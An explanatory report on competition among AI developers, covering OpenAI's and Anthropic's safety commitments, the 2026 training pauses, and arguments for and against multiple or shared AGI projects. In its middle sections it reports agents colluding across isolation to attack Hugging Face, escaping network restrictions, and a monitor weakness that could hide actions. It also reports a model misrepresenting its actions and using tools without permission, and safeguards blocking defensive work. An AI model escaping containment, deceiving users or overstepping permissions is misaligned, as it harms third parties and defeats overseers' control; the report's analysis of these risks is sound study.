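In the 2013 model with public information, the leader can take every precaution if the runner-up would rather help than overtake it. OpenAI's promise to help therefore matters most when OpenAI is second. But the leader has to believe the promise, and a third developer close behind that hasn't made one could still force the leader to hurry.

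The charter's promise to help a value-aligned rival is hard to believe because it doesn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned. Presumably OpenAI does, and it has a strong interest in deciding that the rival isn't. Seven months before the draft, Sutskever and Brockman had agreed with Musk that the head of DeepMind, then their most important rival, might create a dictatorship, so it is hard to imagine them handing their work over to him.

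OpenAI's trigger for stepping aside suits a race with one clear leader. The leading developers are only weeks apart, so if a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI probably would too. OpenAI could then say that the rival wasn't ahead. If several companies had made the same promise, they might all agree that one of them should step aside, but each might conclude that it should be another company.

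OpenAI has never publicly used the clause or named a project that would qualify. The clause survived the 2025 restructuring, as Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. The agreement also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on matters of safety and security. If stepping aside for a rival counts as a safety and security matter, the directors couldn't refuse just because it would cost investors money. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

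### What OpenAI says now

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that none of them mentions stepping aside for another project. Altman also left out the charter's statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to succeed. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but gave no reason for either omission.

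Willison (2026) reports that another arrangement tied to AGI appeared to end the next day, 27 April. Under this clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

In place of the assist clause, Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This suits a close race better in some ways, because nobody has to identify a single leader or judge whether a rival has the right values, and several developers could slow down together without any of them giving up its place. But it is only an expectation, with no trigger and no promise of specific action. A later OpenAI policy statement makes a firmer commitment to slow or stop work on systems the company can't make safe enough, though that commitment covers only its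 own systems and would apply even if it had no rivals.

The 2018 charter is still on OpenAI's website with the assist clause intact, so the company now has two sets of principles. The agreement with California refers to the charter, while OpenAI (2026) said in a June policy agenda that the five newer principles guide its work. The agreement requires OpenAI to warn the Attorney General before certain changes, including any change to its mission, but amending the charter isn't on that list. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission, then due soon, whether it still stands by the clause and how it has prepared to carry it out.

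## What has competition done to safety work at AI companies?

AI companies often have to choose between speed and safety, for example when they decide how long to test a model or when to stop training one. Companies have published some of these decisions, and insiders have described others. That competition caused them is usually an inference, because mistakes or impatient customers can lead to the same decisions.

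### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to check new models for dangers. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week in 2025. One current tester called this "reckless".

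The Financial Times, which also reported that the tests had become less thorough, relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). All eight are unlikely to have imagined the same change, but they were anonymous, so outsiders can't check which models they worked on or what other tests OpenAI ran. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), said under his own name when he left in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to products, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. His complaint was about the company's priorities and doesn't confirm the testing times.

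City AM and Investing.com both link the cuts to competition, noting that OpenAI was racing its rivals at the time, but this doesn't prove that competition caused them. GPT-4 was a large, unfamiliar advance, and a modest update to a familiar model may need less testing. OpenAI was also using what it called "scalable evaluations", which presumably take less time than tests by people.

However, competition had made long tests a much greater disadvantage for developers. GPT-4 was tested for six months and still led Epoch's index for almost a year, but a developer that tested a model for that long could now expect three or four others to take the lead in the meantime.

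### Rules that depend on rivals

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

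A rival can trigger this clause only by releasing a system, not by training a dangerous one in secret or using it only internally. OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, but it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, which should at least let outsiders know when it has made one.

Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 in whole steps, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless rival releases a high-risk system at 3. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 4. If every careful developer had the same rule, they could all drop to 4, but they wouldn't keep undercutting one another, because none could go lower unless the careless rival did.

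The condition about overall risk should prevent some of these reductions. A second unprotected model may add little danger if criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's, but a system that might do harm without being asked adds a risk of its own. If each of two such systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, so carelessness at OpenAI would nearly double the risk already created by a careless rival.

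Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, a change that does not depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that its system of safety levels "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

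Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributed this to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

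In an appendix, Anthropic made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
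| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise fits the 2013 race model with public information, where a larger lead allows more care. The second is a sensible strategy for a stag hunt, but every relevant competitor has to qualify. If four competitors each had an independent 90% chance of qualifying, the chance that all four would qualify is about 66%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about its competitors' precautions, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

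So Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a race is most dangerous. But if it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others already pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. In April, Anthropic strengthened some of this oversight by giving the Trust power to request an outside review of its risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, keeps the appendix on competitors.

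This is the best documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company gives competition as the reason. However, Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was preparing for careless rivals, and no particular rival had forced it to change. It also had a technical reason for some of the changes. It had found lists of precautions for future models too rigid, so it replaced them with a demand for strong safety arguments. That doesn't explain why it stopped promising to meet the standard alone.

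In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that blaming competitive pressure for the decision was oversimplified but didn't seem wrong. He also reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the old promise as unconditional, so making it depend on others was a massive change.

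If Anthropic could withdraw a promise before it was tested, other companies have less reason to rely on its new promises. But rivals may find it easier to believe a company that promises to be careful only when they are, because it gives up less by keeping its word.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, companies began to slow down without a joint agreement. OpenAI's first pauses followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The company was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could hack. It meant to keep about 1,200 of them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

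Much of what OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

| What OpenAI stopped | How the pause ended |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks, with better-protected systems and more monitoring |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | It restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements |
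| All training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after an agent reached the internet on 20 September | It resumed training on 1 October, after repairs and further tests |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It dropped the release and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The September incident was much smaller than the attack in July. An agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed, so staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

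During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI called this "the responsible approach" for now.

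OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume frontier training. Later in October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found while reviewing OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

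OpenAI's written rules gave it little guidance. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. OpenAI had not made that update when it restarted its largest run in August, or when it declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. It had announced new safeguards in the meantime, but it was choosing the standard while also judging whether it had met that standard.

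By their own accounts, other companies slowed down too. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it later published figures showing that restricting one model doesn't necessarily slow a company's research as a whole.

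On 7 August OpenAI limited work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total for the work the paper analysed fell by only about 2%.

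This could still have made OpenAI safer, since it moved work away from the model that worried the company most. It also means that the length of a pause can exaggerate the sacrifice. The earlier shutdown, on 20 July, was a bigger sacrifice because it stopped the service that OpenAI used for training and sharply reduced the computing power going to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's rivals kept working. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As Willison noted that day, Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke.

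But it's hard to say that rivals gained because OpenAI had paused. They had probably planned most of these releases months earlier, and OpenAI was still level with Anthropic on Epoch's index at the end of November.

The two general pauses in training were also short, lasting 25 days altogether. Even if they had delayed all of OpenAI's progress by that long, they would have set the company back about one point on Epoch's index, at the index's usual rate of growth. A six-month pause would have set it back about seven points, which is close to the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models. OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and remain near the front, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for six months while its rivals continued.

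### Competition, error and impatient customers

OpenAI appears to have acted with the haste one would expect in a race before the Hugging Face attack. Its staff decided on 27 June to let the hacking test continue, and a week later the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and, according to Not For Private Gain, resumed its hacking tests three days later.

But the public evidence points more directly to mistakes, which a company with no competitors could also have made. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board a month before the on-call staff made their decision. OpenAI later said that, with hindsight, some of the warning signs could have led it to respond earlier. It had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and the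 monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running on this test.

Competition may still have made them more likely. Monitoring every test takes staff and computing power that a company could use to get ahead, and stopping a test delays the model. Showing this would take evidence such as a message in which someone refused to stop a test because of a rival's launch, and none of these accounts contains one.

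Customers who want better products soon can put pressure on a company even when it has no rivals, but that company can keep them waiting because they have nowhere else to go. A company with competitors could lose them, so customer pressure and competition aren't wholly separate explanations for short tests.

The pauses aren't clear evidence of good intentions either. OpenAI paused after two serious security failures, while it faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and an upcoming Senate hearing on AI agents. It may have wanted to prevent another attack, to avoid stricter regulation, or both. But the pauses show that competition doesn't always stop a leading company from slowing down.

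OpenAI's framework allows for the possibility of a race to the bottom, and Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expects a version of one, but neither document records an actual case.

### What buyers reward

Companies might also be careful because customers prefer reliable systems. The best example is probably GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier models did. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the model also used outside tools without permission.

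A business that wants an AI to work unsupervised has little use for one that lies about what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. The commercial reason makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI will sacrifice profit for safety, but stronger evidence that the market sometimes rewards the safer choice.

Jain's team found the deception in internal tests, but customers might have taken much longer to notice it. If a model hid its failures well enough, customers might even prefer it to an honest one, because it would seem to finish more tasks.

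Customers also have little influence over what happens before a release. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal research model. OpenAI had never intended to release the research models it was training at the time, so no customer could have rejected this model for being unsafe, and Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in the test.

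Customers' preferences can work against safety when the danger is that customers themselves will misuse a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals mostly protect potential victims of hacking, but OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A competitor with weaker safeguards could offer those customers a more convenient product.

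Monitoring creates a similar problem. OpenAI estimates that its new system for catching dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A competitor without such a system could do about 20% more of that work with the same chips, and its customers could not easily tell that the monitoring was missing.

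## What speaks for many independent projects?

In most of the race models, an extra competitor adds danger but no benefit. Defenders of rivalry think these models leave out a lot. Separate projects can try different designs, look for one another's mistakes and compete for customers. As long as their capabilities stay close, none of them can dictate to everyone else.

### More attempts at a hard problem

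The economic case for duplicating research comes from work on weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing designs the US Air Force should pay for before choosing one. He returned to the question in a 1961 article. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines and extends that article's main example.

In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show either a good design (a 40% chance), which needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one (60%), which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes and develop the best.

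| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because a good design saves more than the second prototype costs. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

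Scherer added the last row, building the prototypes one after another, which Nelson hadn't considered. This strategy is the slowest but also the cheapest, so the case for working in parallel depends on how harmful a delay would be. People who think AGI is coming too fast would count the extra months as a benefit.

Nelson argued in his RAND study that parallel projects make the most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Safe AGI clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. Researchers can try many ideas cheaply on small models, but if the worst safety problems appear only in the most capable systems, as Anthropic has argued, a real test of a safe design requires a frontier model.

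Parallel research also doesn't require rivals, because one sponsor can fund several approaches. Scherer's most famous case is the atomic bomb, for which the US government backed five ways of producing fissile material, at an expected $100 million each, and then took four of them into production. The method that looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a government that backed only its favourite could easily have chosen badly. Independent companies have the advantage only if a single organisation would give up too early on ideas its leaders disliked.

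### When more attempts add danger

Suppose five independent projects each have a 30% chance of finding a safe design. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose each also has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that none does is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one disaster.

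The two numbers differ in a way that *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes for public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who provides them. Some are best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. If one laboratory finds a cure for a disease, it doesn't matter that the others failed. Others are weakest-link goods, which depend only on the smallest contribution, as when each landowner on an island builds part of a sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

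Only one project has to find a safe design, provided that the others adopt it, so a safe design is a best-shot good. But avoiding disaster is close to a weakest-link good, because a single reckless project can cause one even if all the others are careful.

Suppose that each project has a 30% chance of finding a safe design, a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 65% chance of doing neither, and that a disaster ruins everything even if another project has succeeded. With n independent projects, the chance of at least one safe design and no disaster is 0.95ⁿ − 0.65ⁿ.

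| Projects | At least one safe design | At least one disaster | Safe design and no disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 48% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 58% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 66% |
| 6 | 88% | 26% | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 59% |

The chance of a good result is highest with six projects, but going from three to six raises it by only 8 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to end up with neither a good result nor a disaster. If people would only have to try again later, three projects may well be better than six.

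Taking turns would be safer still. If the five projects went one at a time and stopped at the first safe design or disaster, the chance of a good result would rise from 66% to 76% and the chance of disaster would fall from 23% to 13%. This is because the process would often end before the later projects took their risks. But it would take longer, and somebody would have to make the other projects wait.

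The argument for many attempts is strongest where a failed attempt does little harm, as in theoretical work or experiments on weak models. More groups are almost always better in such work. The argument is weakest where each attempt means building and running a system that could cause a disaster. One could therefore want dozens of groups working on safety but only a few building the most capable systems.

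Each project's 30% chance may also fall as more projects join. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued that people should be most tempted to leave the work to others for best-shot goods and least tempted for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A developer that expects a rival to solve the safety problem has less reason to fund its own attempt. If each of the five tried less hard and had only a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 41%, about half what it was when each had a 30% chance.

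### Shared methods and shared mistakes

These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. AGI developers hire from the same small pool of researchers and read many of the same papers, so an idea that fails at one company may well fail at the others. If all five relied on the same method, and it worked for all or for none, the chance that at least one produced a safe design would be 30%, the same as for a single project. If there were a 50% chance that they all relied on one method and a 50% chance that they were independent, the figure would be 57%.

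Shared methods may reduce the danger by less than they reduce the chance that at least one project succeeds. Five companies with the same design still have their own staff, computers and shortcuts, so each can have its own accident. In the worst case, the five together would be no more likely to succeed than a single project, at 30%, but would still have the 23% chance of disaster that comes with five separate projects. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. The break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest that the companies share a weakness and that each can still do damage separately.

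Independent projects still have reason to share what they learn. Scherer found that parallel research is more beneficial when projects can learn from one another during the work, and a safe design helps everyone only if its discoverer shares it. Projects lose the benefit of independence when they adopt the same method before anyone knows whether it works.

A race may encourage researchers to converge on one approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that researchers often know the same problems and the same approaches to them, even in applied fields where companies keep much of their knowledge private. They can therefore choose the same one without copying anyone.

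A winner-take-all prize can reward a company for trying a different approach from its rivals. Suppose four developers use the same approach, which has a 40% chance of working, and if it works they all finish together and one of them wins at random. A fifth developer that joins them has an 8% chance of winning. If it tries a different approach with only a 30% chance of working, its chance of winning rises to about 20%, mainly because it wins outright when its approach works and the common one fails.

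Racing favours variety among fast methods, but it discourages slower ones even when they are much safer. If everyone knows that the common approach will produce AGI in five years, a developer whose safer approach takes eight is certain to lose the race.

*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms duplicate research more than they should, partly because too many of them enter.

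### Rivals as critics and employers

Competitors have the skill to find faults in one another's systems and a reason to publicise them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, gives perhaps the strongest case for several projects. It argues that merging them would leave fewer people with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. Forethought also expects companies to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

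However, rivals can easily test only the models a company releases. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, which no competitor could have examined. A company may also keep quiet about a fault in a rival's model if its own model has it too.

Competition also gives staff somewhere else to go. If only one organisation were building AGI, a researcher who thought it reckless would have to give up work on AGI to leave. With several, the researcher can move to a competitor, so managers who ignore safety staff risk losing them. Anthropic exists because its founders could leave OpenAI and keep working on AGI. Jan Leike, who complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, moved to Anthropic soon after he resigned.

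But when cautious people leave a project, they are no longer there to object. If they all gather at one company, that company becomes more careful and the others less so. This may be an improvement if the most careful project decides the outcome, but it makes things worse if the least careful one does.

### Cheaper and better products

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia and Meta, published an open letter defending open-weight models. The letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that competition lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI instead of leaving them "concentrated in a few hands". It also describes a small number of closed models as single points of failure. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but think that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

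According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents because the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM, an open-weight model. A customer with only one supplier would have had no way around the refusal. However, having several suppliers also helps an attacker whom a careful developer has turned away.

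The letter's backers also had commercial reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. They studied 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how low profit margins were after the cost of capital. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%. On their preferred curve, the same industry would produce about 36% less innovation than at the peak with a margin of 10%, where competition is weaker, and about 31% less with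 a margin of 1%, where it is fiercer.

Aghion and colleagues argue that competition affects firms differently depending on how close they are to their rivals. Firms that are level earn little under strong competition, so they innovate to escape it. Strong competition discourages a firm that is far behind, because it would earn little even if it caught up. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes such as privatisations and the European single market, which altered competition for reasons mostly unrelated to innovation, and found nearly the same curve.

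The leading AGI developers are nearly level, so on this explanation competition should push them hard to innovate. But they are hard to place on the curve. OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, but such losses come largely from heavy spending on training and expansion, so they are weak evidence of how far competition has lowered its prices.

The finding supports the claim that rivalry brings better products, at least up to a point. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, so it doesn't show that rivalry makes products safer. In the race models, the same wish to escape a close rival leads developers to cut precautions.

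### Rivalry as a check on power

If AGI gives whoever controls it enormous power, several developers with similar systems can limit what any one of them does. This was part of Goertzel and Pitt's case for open-source AGI. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that several projects could remove much of the worry about one dominant project.

Forethought argues that a developer with competitors has to sell its best systems or lose customers to someone who will, so people outside the company get powerful AI too. Rivals might also discover "secret loyalties", hidden behaviour that makes an AI serve one person or group. A single project could promise wide access and outside checks and later break those promises, whereas a company with rivals would be worse off if it did so. Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would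 probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain.

Sam Altman has also said that nobody should control AGI alone. Desmarais reports that he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and proposed sharing the technology so that no one has the ring. In OpenAI's 2026 principles, Altman contrasts control by a few companies with power held "in a decentralized way by people". But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that he promises wide access to AGI, not many competing providers. People who rent an AI from one company have much less power than the company, which can raise the price, change the rules or cut them off.

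Open weights make users more independent, since a company can't take back a model they have already downloaded. But Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues that AI can spread through the whole economy while a few companies still own the most powerful systems. Even supporters of decentralisation partly agree. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report for the Decentralization Research Center, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen found working alternatives in most parts of the industry, but not in chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training. Control of AGI would probably depend on those two.

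Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would make this concentration permanent. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that the institute's model was six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected that whoever had the strongest model at the start of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown "is not a neutral safety policy". Both work for developers that would lose from a freeze, but they could still be right about who would benefit.

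Continuing the race could also concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI decides what happens next. That project might hand power back, for instance by releasing its model, but nobody could force it to. The faster AI improves, the more likely this concentration of power becomes.

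Rivals can therefore restrain one another only as long as none pulls far ahead, and Yudkowsky feared that one would. If he was right, starting with five projects would do little to prevent one from dominating at the end, and the winner might have cut its precautions to get there first.

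## Would one shared project be safer?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that if one project may end up dominating AGI anyway, the rivals might do better to agree on it in advance and run it together. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, he expected developers who had stopped competing to move more slowly and spend more on safety. He also expected them to share more ideas about safety, do less damage fighting over the lead and spread the benefits more fairly. This fits the 2013 race model, in which Armstrong and colleagues, including Bostrom, found that extra teams usually increase the danger.

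Bostrom thought rivals might agree to share the benefits more readily than expected, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100, and its satisfaction is the square root of what it gets. Its expected satisfaction from racing is 0.7 × √100 = 7. Half the prize for certain gives √50, or about 7.07, so it should agree to share equally even though it is more likely to win. If it valued every unit equally, it would expect 70 from racing and refuse to settle for 50. Bostrom warned that extra wealth might matter more to rich people in future, for instance if it could buy them extra time, which would make sharing harder.

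Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will gain most, but few people consider the subject important then. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". A developer gives up little by endorsing this principle. OpenAI's charter promises something similar, but OpenAI is still racing. One commenter on the guide expected everyone to support the principle until somebody gained an advantage.

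Miles Brundage, who later wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* with Askell and Hadfield, replied that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will improve quickly once it gets close to superintelligence. A very secretive international project makes less sense if AI improves gradually over a long period.

### Designs for a shared project

The mildest proposal is a research centre modelled on CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for one in Europe. Its publisher, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the first members would be countries in the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise them. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank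 (as the International Center for Future Generations), proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. It also recommended that the centre pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once, which would keep some of the benefits of parallel research.

But companies could carry on as before, and if the centre built frontier models it would become one more competitor. Some supporters want it to compete. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argues that Europe can't afford to depend on AI from elsewhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for countries caught between two dominant AI powers. A centre that only studied safety wouldn't add to the race, but Chatham House points out that it would need privileged access to companies' models and training data.

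*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes ending the race by law. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs and would verify one another's compliance. They would also stop exporting advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

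Any country could join MAGIC, but few people would see its most advanced research. Scientists would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from building AGI illegally, so the same organisation would both develop AGI and help police its potential rivals.

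A third model is Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested money in exchange for satellite service, a financial return and free access to the resulting inventions. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

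Votes depended on how much each member used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but important decisions required another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra share needed for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. The founders negotiated the agreement in two years, partly by keeping the group small and promising to renegotiate later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%.

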